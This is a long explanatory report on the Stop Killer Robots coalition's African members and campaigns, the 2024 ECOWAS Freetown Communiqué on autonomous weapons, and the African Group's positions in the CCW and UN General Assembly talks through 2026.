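# Stop Killer Robots in Africa: member organisations, regional meetings and states' positions on an autonomous-weapons treaty

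## What is Stop Killer Robots, and who belongs to it in Africa?

Stop Killer Robots is an international coalition of non-governmental organisations that campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons systems. These are weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. The definition covers a drone that patrols an area and strikes whatever fits a programmed profile, but not one whose pilot picks each target from a screen. United Nations texts often call these weapons "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS.

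The coalition wants states to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, which diplomats call the two-tier approach. Its standard is meaningful human control, which means that people must understand a weapon's use of force and be able to limit and stop it. Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British member organisation, set out the conditions in 2018, in remarks reported by the South African newspaper City Press. The technology has to be predictable, the user has to have the relevant information, and people have to be able to exercise judgement and intervene in time. A weapon launched by a soldier can still fail that test if the soldier has no idea what it will hit or when. The coalition also wants a prohibition on autonomous weapons that target people, and it pressed for this in Geneva in March 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025*.

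In April 2018 the coalition, then called the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, wanted a treaty by the end of 2019 that would ban the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons. By September 2021 its membership rules referred to both prohibition and regulation. The campaign's older tallies of supportive governments therefore count calls for a ban, not support for the two-tier treaty now proposed.

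Governments discuss autonomous weapons in two forums with different voting rules. One is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts particular weapons that strike indiscriminately or cause unnecessary suffering. Its member states, called High Contracting Parties, meet in Geneva and decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on autonomous weapons. Since 2024 the group's chair has circulated successive drafts of elements for an instrument, known as the rolling text. *Report on Activities* (Wareham and Kantack, 2020) describes the effect of the consensus rule in November 2019, when Russia and the United States opposed any legally binding instrument (a treaty or a protocol to one) and the parties agreed to go on talking. The CCW's Seventh Review Conference ended on 21 November 2026 without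 a mandate to negotiate such an instrument.

Every member state has a vote in the United Nations General Assembly in New York, and a majority is enough. On 29 October 2026 its disarmament committee, the First Committee, adopted its fourth resolution on autonomous weapons in four years, with 163 states in support, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Latest news*. These resolutions are not binding, and the majority has used them partly to press the CCW talks in Geneva. The December 2025 resolution, which 164 states supported, called on the CCW's parties to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations".

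The choice of forum matters particularly to Africa because some African governments have not joined the CCW. At the time of the November 2019 meeting, Egypt and Sudan had signed the convention but not joined it, and Ghana, Mozambique and Somalia had not signed it. All five attended but had no say in the decision, whereas they can all vote at the UN General Assembly in New York.

### The coalition and its rules

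A group of non-governmental organisations formed the Stop Killer Robots coalition in October 2012 and launched it publicly in 2013. Human Rights Watch coordinated it until 2021. Another member, Mines Action Canada, then handled the coalition's money and staff until 2025, when the coalition became an independent Swiss association with a secretariat in Geneva.

Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2024* gives 274 member organisations in 71 countries in March 2025. The coalition's speaker at the First Committee on 17 October 2025 put the number at over 270 (*80th session of the United Nations General Assembly, First Committee*, 2025). The campaign counted 301 members in 76 countries by the end of that year, and its website advertised more than 300 by mid-2026. The October figure was probably the March count rounded down, so the growth to 301 did not necessarily happen in the last weeks of 2025.

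Any non-governmental organisation may apply to join Stop Killer Robots, and membership is free. Applicants must support the coalition's demand for prohibitions and regulations that keep force under meaningful human control, and must accept a membership agreement and a code of conduct. Under the campaign's *Membership Procedures* (2021), staff check each application and a steering committee decides on it. The committee may reject an applicant that has given misleading information or whose conduct might damage the campaign's reputation, and it may expel a member that fundamentally changes its position on fully autonomous weapons. Universities can join as academic partners. Companies, politicians and individuals can endorse the call without becoming members.

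Members promise to work for the treaty, but the published procedures set no minimum level of activity. An African organisation's name on the list is evidence that it endorsed the demand at some point, but not of how much it has done since.

African organisations help run the coalition. Two of the steering committee's nine members in 2025 had a base in Africa. The Cultural Youth Movement Education Foundation is a Nigerian youth organisation with a presence in nearly 90 universities and colleges. Protection against Armaments and Their Consequences, usually called Protection, works from Egypt and France and has campaigned against landmines since 1998. Stop Killer Robots' *About Us* lists twelve committee members, and the same two are the only African ones. The five paid staff whose base the website gives all work outside Africa, three in London, one in Ontario and one in Geneva.

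### Members in Africa

Stop Killer Robots' published member list had headings for 18 African countries on 14 November 2025. The saved copy from that date lists 30 organisations under 11 of the headings and none under the other 7, so 30 is a minimum. The table groups the entries by African Union region.

| Region | Named members | Heading without names |
|---|---|---|
| West | Nigeria (13), Ghana (2) | Burkina Faso, Côte d'Ivoire, Sierra Leone |
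| Central | Cameroon (5), Burundi (1), Gabon (1) | Democratic Republic of the Congo |
| East | Somalia (3), Kenya (1) | Uganda |
| Southern | Mozambique (1), Namibia (1), South Africa (1) | Zimbabwe |
| North | Libya (1) | Egypt |

Other campaign documents fill some of the gaps. Protection is the obvious entry for Egypt. In Zimbabwe the campaign works with the national section of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), a feminist peace organisation with sections in more than forty countries. Sierra Leone was among the countries where the coalition paid for members' activities in 2024 and early 2025. The list is also incomplete for countries where it names members. Its five Cameroonian entries omit WILPF Cameroon, which has campaigned on the issue since 2018.

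The list also has a short section for regional organisations, which includes the Institute for Security Studies (ISS), a research institute with its head office in Pretoria. The ISS published an analysis of African positions in November 2026.

Twelve of the thirty named groups mention women in their names, from Femmes Unies pour la Paix dans la Région des Grands Lacs in Burundi to the Upper West Rural Women Association in Ghana. Nigeria has several environmental groups, such as the Organisation for the Sustenance of the Nigerian Environment, and Cameroon has two youth groups. One of Somalia's three members is a human rights news agency. Judging by their names, perhaps three groups specialise in weapons: Assalama for Mines and UXO Action in Libya, which deals with unexploded ordnance; the International Disarmament Initiative South Africa; and the Nigerian women's branch of a small-arms network.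 For most African members, autonomous weapons are presumably one concern among many, and usually not the one they were founded for.

More than half of the thirty are in Nigeria and Cameroon, and 36 of the 54 African states in the United Nations have no heading. In the north, the list includes Egypt and Libya but not Algeria, Morocco or Tunisia. Across the Sahel, it includes only Burkina Faso, leaving out Mali, Niger, Chad and Sudan. Ethiopia, Tanzania, Angola, Zambia and all the island states are also absent. Groups may still be active in countries without a heading. World BEYOND War, an anti-war network founded in 2014, belongs to the coalition as an international body and has chapters in three such countries, Senegal, the Gambia and Togo.

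### What members have done

Stop Killer Robots' best-documented African project is a drive to get members of parliament to sign a short pledge. Signatories undertake to support their governments in negotiating new international law on autonomous weapons. Any sitting member of a national, regional or international parliament can sign by email, and signing does not oblige them to vote for anything.

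World BEYOND War's Cameroon chapter led the drive. Guy Feugap founded the chapter in November 2020 and now organises for the network across Africa. He writes in *Campaigning in Africa to Stop Killer Robots* that the global campaign paid the chapter to mobilise others, starting with online meetings between chapter coordinators and some of WILPF's African sections. Chapters in Senegal, the Gambia, Togo and Nigeria then printed letters and took them to members of parliament and parliamentary parties. In Cameroon, campaigners held two webinars and met some deputies and senators in person, according to Cameroon for World BEYOND War's *2024 Annual Report* (2025). The coalition contributed 2,428,054 CFA francs (about 4,000 US dollars) for the year.

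Two chapters, those in Burundi and Mali, stayed out. The Burundi chapter cited the unstable political situation. Cameroon for a World BEYOND War reports that the Mali chapter declined because the ruling military was using "this technology" against armed groups in the north, which made a public campaign difficult. The report does not specify which weapons it means and does not prove that Mali has used autonomous ones. The Mali chapter's reason helps explain why the campaign has almost no members in the Sahel, where campaigning means criticising a military government in the middle of a war.

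The drive brought the coalition its first signatures from African parliamentarians, in the Gambia and Nigeria. The coalition announced them in its report for the year to March 2025, among 132 signatories in 17 countries. During 2025 it added signatories from Nigeria and Sierra Leone. Neither annual report gives a total for Africa, and neither lists Cameroon, Senegal or Togo, where the chapters also lobbied, among the signatories' countries.

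Fifty people attended a youth forum in Fajara, the Gambia, on 31 May 2025, according to *Youth in The Gambia Take Stand Against Weapons and War* (Mboob, 2025). Abdoulie Njai, a member of parliament, called for a national law banning killer robots, and the organisers promised to keep pressing for legislation. Mboob, who coordinates the Gambian chapter, does not mention a bill.

WILPF's work in Cameroon began earlier. On 14 May 2018 the league and some nine other organisations launched the campaign there to get the government to join the states that wanted a ban. Feugap, then a communications officer in its disarmament programme, is the main source for Villes et Communes' *Campaign to stop “killer robots” launched in Cameroon* (2018). The article describes the weapons as tiny devices that kill at random and could destroy a whole nation, which is far from any definition used in Geneva. In August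 2019 WILPF gathered more than ten organisations in Douala to prepare an advocacy document. Esong's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019) covered the event for the newspaper Cameroon Tribune. In February 2023 about 60 people, many of them technology students, attended a conference in the town of Dschang. Feugap (2023) lists five organisers, including WILPF Cameroon and the World BEYOND War chapter.

These groups overlap, so the five or six Cameroonian entries on a membership list represent fewer separate campaigns than that. Feugap has worked for both WILPF and World BEYOND War, and the current coordinator of the World BEYOND War chapter is also WILPF Cameroon's logistics manager.

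WILPF Cameroon conceded in UNA-UK's *Stop the killer robots, it’s now or never* (2019) that many Africans find autonomous weapons an insignificant issue, and that the subject fits less easily into working agendas than small arms do. Tanda, in *Killer Robots*, records similar resistance from people who consider hunger and poverty more pressing. WILPF makes the case for prevention. To its knowledge, no African state was developing such weapons in 2019, but it expected the continent to suffer badly from their use, as a testing ground for foreign technology and as a place where authoritarian rulers might buy it. Ayo Ayoola-Amale, president of WILPF Ghana, argues that the weapons are hard to stop once armies have deployed them. This reasoning is coherent, but early action is a lot to ask of organisations whose members already live with armed conflict fought with conventional weapons.

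African campaigners have also gone to Geneva, at first in very small numbers. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Campaign Delegation* (2016) for the April expert meeting covers about forty people and names ten countries they came from, none of them African. The campaign's *Campaign Delegation* (2016) for the December Review Conference includes Egypt in its list of countries.

In November 2019 the coalition's 28-member delegation included Ayman Sorour of Protection and Sylvie Ndongmo of WILPF, a Cameroonian who is now WILPF's international president. It also included Thompson Chengeta, a lawyer and former fellow at the University of Pretoria. The coalition sponsored Egyptian and Nigerian campaigners to attend the August 2024 session. That November Edwick Madzimure of WILPF Zimbabwe spoke for the whole coalition at the CCW's annual meeting (Stop Killer Robots, *Statement to the CCW annual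 Meeting of High Contracting Parties, 13-15 November*, 2024). In 2025 the sponsored campaigners in Geneva came from ten countries, of which only Zimbabwe was African. The delegation to the General Assembly's consultations in New York in May 2025 came from 16 countries, four of them African: Egypt, Nigeria, South Africa and Zimbabwe.

### Whether members have changed a government's position

No available record shows an African government changing its position because of a member's work. The Cameroonian case comes closest to a test, because the organisers expected the government to join the call for a ban by the end of August or early November 2018. Cameroon was not among the thirty countries, eight of them African, on the campaign's 25 October 2019 list of those calling for a ban. Human Rights Watch published the same thirty names in 2020.

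In an April 2018 newspaper article, Chengeta also urged South Africa to join Algeria, Egypt, Ghana, Uganda and Zimbabwe in calling for a ban, but South Africa is on neither list. The University of Pretoria's *South Africa should lead effort to ban slaughterbots* (2018) summarises the article. Both lists count only national calls for a complete ban, so they would omit a government that preferred regulation or spoke only through a group of states.

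States' positions also do not closely match where the campaign has members. Algeria, Djibouti and Morocco had all called for a ban by the end of 2018, but none of them had a heading on the member list in November 2025. Egypt, Ghana and Zimbabwe had called for one before the Geneva meeting of April 2016, and the campaign named no African country in its delegation to that meeting. Campaigners may have lobbied governments at home or in embassies without any record of it, and campaigners from other continents were certainly talking to African diplomats. The campaign could have influenced Namibia, which has a listed member, Southern Africa NGOs on Human Security. Namibia joined the call on 24 October 2019, in a month when the campaign met representatives of dozens of countries in New York. Wareham and Kantack give the date of Namibia's decision but do not credit anyone with it.

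The campaign describes its own work more confidently. The Cameroon chapter wrote that its talks with parliamentarians were "a crucial step" towards a ban, but neither annual report records a subsequent Cameroonian signature. The coalition's largest African claim concerns the April 2024 conference of West African states in Freetown, which called for a binding treaty. Stop Killer Robots says it supported the meeting, but does not specify whether it provided money, speakers or help with the text. Sierra Leone, the host, had first spoken on autonomous weapons at the Human Rights Council on 30 May 2013, within months of the campaign's launch.

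## What did West African states agree in Freetown in April 2024?

Members of the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS), a regional bloc that then had fifteen members, met at a conference in Freetown, the capital of Sierra Leone, on 17 and 18 April 2024. In ECOWAS's *Communiqué of the Regional Conference on the Peace and Security Aspects* (2024), usually called the Freetown Communiqué, their representatives committed to supporting the urgent negotiation of a treaty on autonomous weapons. The commitment is political and not legally binding. It does not specify which weapons a treaty should prohibit, and it is uncertain how many governments support it.

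### Why Sierra Leone hosted it

Two events at the United Nations prompted the conference. In July 2023 Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to conclude a treaty by 2026 that would prohibit autonomous weapons that operate without human control and cannot comply with the law of armed conflict, and regulate all other autonomous weapons. On 22 December 2023 the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on the subject, 78/241, which instructed Guterres to collect states' views. Sierra Leone co-sponsored the resolution and then offered to host a regional meeting, according to its reply in the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024).

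Sierra Leone's president, Julius Maada Bio, opened the conference. In his *Keynote Address* (2024), he claimed a "pivotal role" for his country in drafting the resolution. *S/L Hosts ECOWAS Conference on Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Fullah, 2024) goes further and credits the resolution to Sierra Leone's initiative. In its own reply to the UN, the government mentions only co-sponsorship, which is the safer description.

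The timing was useful because a text agreed in mid-April could still go into Guterres's report, which reproduced the views that arrived by 25 May 2024. Sierra Leone had also just taken a seat on the UN Security Council, its first in more than fifty years. Lansana Gberie, its ambassador in Geneva and the chief organiser, said in an interview with Ighobor (2024), *Unregulated Autonomous Weapons Systems Pose Risk to Africa*, that the conference was also useful because it brought in ECOWAS states that had not joined the CCW or had never taken part in the global discussions.

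Gberie's mission briefed the other ECOWAS ambassadors in Geneva on 4 April. Costa Rica's ambassador, Christian Guillermet Fernandez, also spoke. As deputy foreign minister, he had presented the Belén Communiqué, the first regional call for a treaty, in February 2023. According to The Calabash Newspaper's *Freetown to Host Inaugural ECOWAS Summit on Autonomous Weapons Security* (2024), the conference, then two weeks away, was expected to end in a consensus document.

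### What the speakers asked for

Bio called the meeting the first African regional gathering on autonomous weapons. His main worry was that the weapons are easy to copy and transfer, so insurgents, terrorists and criminals could use them against "already fragile societies". He took care not to sound hostile to technology, pointing to his government's science and innovation directorate. He also wanted West Africa to help write the rules and "not be mere recipients, targets or beneficiaries of them".

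Bah (2024), in *Remarks by Dr. Alhaji Sarjoh Bah*, spoke as the African Union's director of conflict management. The African Union remarks contained three proposals:

- bring autonomous weapons under "the ECOWAS Convention", presumably the bloc's 2006 convention on small arms;
- develop a common position for the whole continent;
- have Sierra Leone use its seats on the UN Security Council and the African Union's Peace and Security Council to promote regulation.

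Abdel-Fatau Musah, the ECOWAS commissioner for political affairs, peace and security, told delegates that similar weapons were already attacking from the air without human control. According to allAfrica, he wanted West African leaders to adopt regulations so as not to encourage their use in the region. Musah and Bah both suggested steps West African governments could take without waiting for a global treaty, but the communiqué includes no regional rules of this kind.

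The speakers from outside the region differed over where to negotiate. Conteh (2024) reports in *ECOWAS Adopts Communiqué on Use of Autonomous Weapons in Sub-Region* that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, urged states in a video message to engage in the CCW's expert group. Article 36 argues in *Sierra Leone Regional Conference on the Peace and Security Aspect* that certain states will keep blocking a treaty there, and recommends the General Assembly instead. The West African representatives did not choose between the two forums.

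Campaigners had a visible role in the meeting. Richard Moyes of Article 36 spoke on an expert panel about the two-tier approach, and the Centre for Accountability and Rule of Law, a Freetown organisation, helped with logistics. Fullah writes that the organisers had secured funding but does not name the source. Sierra Leone's deputy foreign minister, Francess Piagie Alghali, commended civil society and international NGOs for their part in adopting the communiqué, though no account identifies who drafted it. The communiqué contains "digital dehumanization", a term Stop Killer Robots often uses for reducing people to data. The phrase could equally have come from the 2023 Caribbean declaration, which also uses it and which the communiqué cites.

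### The reasons and the four commitments

Much of the communiqué's preamble applies to any region, stating that autonomous weapons raise ethical, humanitarian and legal concerns and that people must keep meaningful control over force. On West Africa specifically, the representatives recalled that poor international regulation of weapons had already worsened armed conflict, terrorism and internal disturbances. They expected autonomous weapons to add to these problems, because the weapons may become easy to copy and trade and could reach armed groups and transnational criminal networks. That would threaten the peace that ECOWAS tries to build through economic and political integration.

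They also thought artificial intelligence could support economic growth if countries developed and shared it fairly, but worried that it could otherwise deepen existing social, political and economic divisions. Gberie told Ighobor that autonomous weapons could let highly militarised countries "inflict violence with impunity". In allAfrica's *Africa Cannot Afford to Delay Regulating Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Rahel Hassen of the Institute for Security Studies compares them with cluster munitions, which came from foreign manufacturers and have done lasting harm to African civilians.

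The representatives then made four commitments:

1. to support urgent negotiation of a legally binding instrument with specific prohibitions and regulations, in line with international law and ethical principles;
2. to strengthen regional cooperation and advance common positions that help bring such an instrument about;
3. to promote dialogue with international organisations, civil society, academia and others;
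4. to endorse the process of working towards a common regional position, and to work together on implementing it.

The fourth is unclear because the communiqué refers both to a position that has yet to emerge and to one "as articulated in the communiqué". Gberie seems to have understood the position as unfinished. After the adoption, he told journalists that the conference would help forge a regional position, according to Kamara (2024), in *Bio commits to addressing autonomous weapons challenges*.

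The representatives' most distinctive fear was that these weapons would spread to armed groups, yet they promised nothing on exports, transfers or the security of stockpiles. A treaty between states would mostly have to keep the weapons from armed groups by restricting what governments and manufacturers make and pass on. Sierra Leone partly addressed this in its reply to Guterres, where it called for West African standards on buying, transferring and deploying autonomous weapons. Standards for buying them make sense only if some remain legal, so Sierra Leone was not asking for a complete ban.

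### Comparison with Belén and CARICOM

The communiqué cites two earlier regional texts. The first is the Belén Communiqué, which Latin American and Caribbean governments adopted at a conference in Costa Rica on 23 and 24 February 2023. Just Security's *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations* says over 30 states adopted it, while Scoop's *NZ Killer Robots Campaign Welcomes Major Step Forward* counts 29 participants from the region. Nigeria attended the conference as an observer. The second is the Caribbean Community (CARICOM) declaration made in Port of Spain on 6 September 2023.

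| | Belén Communiqué | CARICOM Declaration | Freetown Communiqué |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main demand | Urgent negotiation of a treaty with prohibitions and regulations | A treaty with prohibitions and regulations | Urgent negotiation of a treaty with prohibitions and regulations |
| Weapons to prohibit, in the main commitment | Not specified | Unpredictable or uncontrollable weapons without meaningful human control; weapons used against people | Not specified |
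| Where to act | The CCW and "other multilateral fora" | The General Assembly and other inclusive forums | Not specified |
| Regional emphasis | Social and humanitarian impact | Diversion to criminals and armed groups; policing and borders | Weak arms controls; spread to armed groups; unequal access to technology |

The first commitment in the Freetown Communiqué closely follows the Belén Communiqué. The English text of the Freetown document has "ethical principles", but Reaching Critical Will's *ECOWAS member states call for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* (2024) quotes the commitment as ending in "ethical perspectives", the phrase used in Belén.

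The concerns raised in Freetown are closer to those of the Caribbean states. CARICOM (2023) also warned about weapons reaching armed groups and terrorists, and it raised concerns about law enforcement and border security, which the West African text does not cover. The Caribbean states were much more precise about the remedy, undertaking to work for a ban on systems "designed or employed to apply force against persons" (quoted in Stop Killer Robots' *Historic Declaration Adopted at CARICOM Conference*, 2023). Such a ban is one of the main demands of the coalition, which was a partner in that conference.

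The Freetown communiqué comes closest to defining prohibited weapons in its preamble, where the representatives "noted" Guterres's call to ban systems without human control. In a diplomatic text, noting a proposal is weaker than supporting it. Gberie nonetheless told Ighobor that in the communiqué the region affirmed its support for negotiating a ban on weapons without meaningful human control. This is a plausible reading of the whole text, but it goes beyond the four commitments.

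### Whom the communiqué commits

Accounts of who adopted the communiqué differ. Stop Killer Robots' *ECOWAS states adopt Freetown Communiqué* says the member states did, while Reaching Critical Will says ECOWAS itself did. The communiqué's own wording is more modest: "We, the representatives of ECOWAS Member States, commit". Sierra Leone changed this to "ECOWAS member states resolved" when it reproduced the commitments in its reply to the United Nations, and it submitted the text as the "agreed position" of those states.

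Sierra Leone justified this by citing the rank of the participants, who included its own head of state. The argument is weak because a host president's attendance cannot commit the other fourteen governments. ECOWAS takes its binding decisions through its Authority of Heads of State and Government and its Council of Ministers, and neither issued the communiqué. It is unclear whether either body endorsed it later, because the news reports on the conference date from April 2024.

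The organisers also did not attach a list of participating states or any signatures. Sierra Leone's foreign ministry referred to "ECOWAS Foreign Ministers" in This Day Sierra Leone's *Sierra Leone hosts first regional conference on autonomous weapons* (2024). The published accounts name only two, Sierra Leone's Timothy Kabba and The Gambia's Mamadou Tangara. Others may well have attended, but it is unproven that all fifteen ECOWAS members agreed.

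Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger are the most doubtful cases. Their military governments announced in January 2024 that they were leaving ECOWAS, but the departure took effect a year later. In April 2024 they were still formally members, although ECOWAS had suspended them over their coups. No account mentions delegates from any of them. By February 2026 they had their own bloc, the Alliance of Sahel States, according to New Vision's *AU asked to end conflicts* (2026).

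A common ECOWAS position would now cover at most twelve states. The three that have left are all fighting armed groups, so the region's plan for keeping autonomous weapons away from such groups would not cover its worst war zone. These three states can still support a treaty on their own, or approve a joint text through the African Union once it readmits them.

### What followed, and other African meetings

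Sierra Leone continued to press the issue at the UN, but few other West African states visibly joined it. Guterres's report of July 2024 contains its reply and a joint one from fourteen states, including Sierra Leone and Nigeria. No other ECOWAS state had replied by the May deadline. When the General Assembly held its first consultations on autonomous weapons, on 12 and 13 May 2025, Kabba spoke at the opening. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) lists Nigeria as the only other ECOWAS speaker. Sierra Leone and Zimbabwe were the only African states to speak in the session on regional conferences. In that session, Stop Killer Robots praised the ECOWAS text alongside the Latin American and Caribbean ones (*Regional and global conferences and other initiatives related to LAWS*, 2025).

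By October 2025 Sierra Leone chaired ECOWAS. In *Statement*, Fawundu (2025) cited that role at the First Committee when supporting UN efforts towards a binding instrument, but did not mention the Freetown Communiqué. He attributed the phrase "Path Towards the Negotiation Process of a Legally Binding Instrument" to resolution 78/241, although it comes from the theme of the Freetown conference. He also repeated, almost word for word, his 2024 call for West African standards on buying and deploying autonomous weapons, which suggests that nobody had yet written them. Five days later Sierra Leone was the only African country among the 21 listed sponsors of the draft resolution in the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025).

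Latin America moved faster after Belén. In the less than seven months before the Caribbean conference, the Organization of American States passed a resolution, the Central American Integration System issued a communiqué and the Central American Parliament adopted a resolution. A director at the International Committee of the Red Cross listed these steps in its *Regulating autonomous weapons*.

The next African meeting with a public record was much smaller. The African Group, the African states that speak jointly at the UN, met in Geneva on 29 October 2025 to discuss autonomous weapons. The United Nations' *African Group meeting on Autonomous Weapons Systems (AWS)* (2025) gives the room, and the timetable allots two hours from one o'clock. No agenda, list of speakers or conclusions were published, so the meeting shows continued interest but nothing more specific.

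Fawundu recalled that the African Union's Peace and Security Council had called for a continental strategy on illicit firearms and emerging weapons systems at its 1085th meeting. That strategy would be broader than the position on autonomous weapons that Bah proposed in Freetown. Two years after his speech, the Stimson Center's *Priorities for Africa* (2026) still recommended that the African Union take part in UN discussions on lethal weapons.

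Other African gatherings have treated autonomous weapons as a matter of military planning. At the 2026 International Security Conference on Africa, its executive director, the retired Rwandan general Frank Mushyo Kamanzi, said autonomous systems were already shaping warfare and border security, KT Press reported. Mali's foreign minister attended. Kenya is to host the next summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, the first in Africa, according to TechCabal's *The global debate over AI warfare is coming to Nairobi*. These summits produce voluntary declarations, and only 35 countries endorsed the 2026 declaration, as Dawan Africa's *Kenya set to host Africa's first global military AI summit* notes. The Nairobi summit will give African governments a larger audience than Freetown did, but it belongs to a process that does not aim at the binding treaty they called for in Freetown.

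## What has the African Group asked for in Geneva and New York?

The African Group has asked for a binding instrument on autonomous weapons since 2018, but its demands have become less absolute. In April 2018 it wanted states to ban weapons outside human control before anyone built them. By August 2026 it asked the CCW's parties to negotiate "an instrument" that combined prohibitions with restrictions and left states free to acquire lawful technology for their defence. At the Review Conference that November, the parties could not agree on the word "negotiate".

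### Whom the Group represents

In New York the Group comprises all 54 African members of the United Nations. At the CCW it is smaller, because only somewhere between 25 and 30 of them have joined the convention. Algeria delivered the August 2026 statement only for "the African States that are high contracting parties", according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

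Nigeria, the continent's most populous country, is the most important African state that is not a party to the convention. It has signed but not ratified it, so it attends as an observer. Egypt, Ghana and Sudan were also not parties at the end of 2019. The Group has not always limited itself to parties, since Nigeria delivered the Group's statement at the parties' annual meeting in 2023.

Observers can speak, but they have less access to the drafting. In June 2026 the chair of the expert group held two rounds of informal consultations on the rolling text with the parties and one separate round with observers. A Geneva statement by the African Group therefore does not bind Nigeria or Egypt, even politically. The Group's statements in New York cover both countries, but all 54 governments have to find the wording acceptable.

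### From a ban to negotiations

South Africa spoke for the African Group in the expert group's general exchange of views in 2018, according to the official report (United Nations, 2018). Stop Killer Robots (2018) dates the African call for a ban to that April's meeting. The African states said that weapons "not under human control should be banned" and that governments should conclude a binding instrument "at the earliest".

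ADR Daily's *Killer Robots are considered weapons of mass destruction* contains longer extracts with the same wording. The Group wanted the weapons banned before they existed, with a moratorium on developing and manufacturing them until the ban took effect. It called letting machines decide who lives or dies "inhumane, abhorrent, repugnant, and against public conscience". It accepted either "meaningful" or "sufficient" as the term for human control, as long as the control met the standards of international law and did not depend on governments' goodwill.

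The Group also cited General Comment No. 3 on the African Charter's right to life, under which any machine autonomy in selecting human targets should be subject to meaningful human control. The Group presented this as something African states had agreed, but the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, a body of independent experts, issues such comments. The text is therefore an authoritative interpretation, not a promise by governments.

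Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) lists Benin as speaking for the Group in a debate on policy options on 29 August 2018. In 2021 the Group called for a binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations. This was not necessarily milder than the ban it sought in 2018, which covered only weapons outside human control and left open what should happen to the rest. The Non-Aligned Movement, with which the African Group usually aligns itself, had already asked for "prohibitions and regulations" in April 2018.

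In March 2026 the Group again backed a binding instrument and joined the states ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counts 46 such states at the end of 2025 and 26 more after the March session. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, also links the increase to the African states.

Automated Decision Research, the monitoring project of Stop Killer Robots, counts states that spoke through a group together with those that spoke for themselves. A group statement requires less of each government. African governments said little on their own, and none is among the 25 countries the project lists as intervening at least five times in the March session. The African Group greatly increased the number of states supporting the text, but other states did most of the arguing over its wording.

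### What Algeria said on 31 August 2026

The expert group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, drew on states' proposals to write the rolling text. The 5 June 2026 version followed the two-tier approach.

The last session of the group's three-year mandate opened on 31 August, and Algeria was the first delegation to speak on the text. The African parties considered the June version "a sufficient foundation for negotiations" and said states could settle their remaining differences during them. They were open to changes that did not weaken the core of the text. They also wanted the Review Conference in November to adopt a negotiating mandate.

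Algeria spoke each time of "an instrument", the term in the expert group's mandate, which deliberately left the legal form open. It did not say "legally binding", although the Group had supported a binding instrument in March. The omission was probably tactical, because reluctant states could more easily accept a request for negotiations on the existing text. It was still a concession, and the legal form became one of the main disputes in November.

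The Group was firmer on the human role. It wanted people to make decisions about force, with measures to ensure this throughout a weapon's design, development and use, and said that "human judgment precedes and informs the exercise of control". On this view, a person has to assess an attack before the system carries it out, so an off switch alone would not be enough. According to Varella, the United States had rejected the term "human control" in March and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

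The statement also included the proviso that the rules should "not constrain the lawful development, acquisition and use of technologies" that states need for legitimate security and defence.

### Does the proviso narrow the demand?

The proviso protects only what is lawful, so it is compatible with a ban on some weapons. If a treaty prohibits a weapon, states that join can no longer lawfully acquire it. The Group asked for prohibitions in the sentence just before the proviso, so it was not adopting the view of Russia, which sees no convincing case for any new restrictions.

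The proviso matters more for weapons that a treaty would regulate but not prohibit. Almost any rule on testing, transfer or use constrains acquisition to some extent, so a government that disliked a rule could quote the African Group against it. It is also unclear whether "such measures", the phrase that introduces the proviso, refers to the prohibitions as well as the restrictions.

The moratorium the Group wanted in 2018 made an exception for technology used for "peaceful and civilian purposes", whereas the 2026 exception is for defence. African governments have become potential buyers of autonomous weapons as well as potential victims, and the Group's language now reflects both interests.

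The idea is an old one in African arms diplomacy. In October 2025 the African Group (2025) reaffirmed the sovereign right of states to acquire, manufacture, export and import conventional arms for their security. It also wanted the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international arms sales, to protect all states "and not just the major international arms producing and exporting States". Algeria made the same point about acquisition in its own name on 24 October 2025, minutes after calling for a binding instrument on autonomous weapons (United Nations, *First Committee, 15th plenary meeting*, 2025).

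The Group worries that countries which already make advanced weapons could write rules that keep others from catching up. This worry is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with the fear of armed groups that West African states expressed in Freetown, because controls on transfers to those groups also restrict governments' purchases.

### Much less attention in New York

The Group says very little about autonomous weapons at the First Committee. In the general debate on 8 October 2025, the African Group (2025) covered them in one short paragraph that also dealt with cybersecurity and artificial intelligence. It wanted human control and accountability to remain central but did not ask for a treaty. The Group announced three draft resolutions of its own for that session, on Africa's nuclear-weapon-free zone, the UN's regional disarmament centre and the dumping of radioactive waste.

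Later that month the African Group delivered a longer statement on conventional weapons, mostly about small arms. Autonomous weapons were the last substantive topic, in paragraph 16 of 17. The Group stressed human responsibility and recalled Secretary-General Guterres's call for a binding instrument by 2026 to prohibit systems that function without human control. It did not make that demand itself, and it did not mention his call to regulate other autonomous weapons.

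Much of this text was old. The cover still carried a date in October 2024, and the latest meetings it welcomed were from June and August of that year. Its complaint about small arms repeats what the African Group (2022) told the same committee three years earlier. Officials evidently update a standing text each year, so the single paragraph on autonomous weapons is weak evidence of how strongly the 54 governments feel about them. The order of the subjects is more informative. The Group begins with small arms, which already kill large numbers of people in Africa.

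### The September report

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) says 128 countries agreed to it. That number is the convention's entire membership, so it means that no party objected. According to Automated Decision Research, only 53 states had spoken on their own behalf in the formal meetings by that morning.

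In den Bosch presented the report the following week to the committee preparing the Review Conference, as the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* shows. Its agreed elements include:

- a characterisation of the weapons;
- prohibitions and regulations based on existing international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict;
- a requirement of "control and human judgment";
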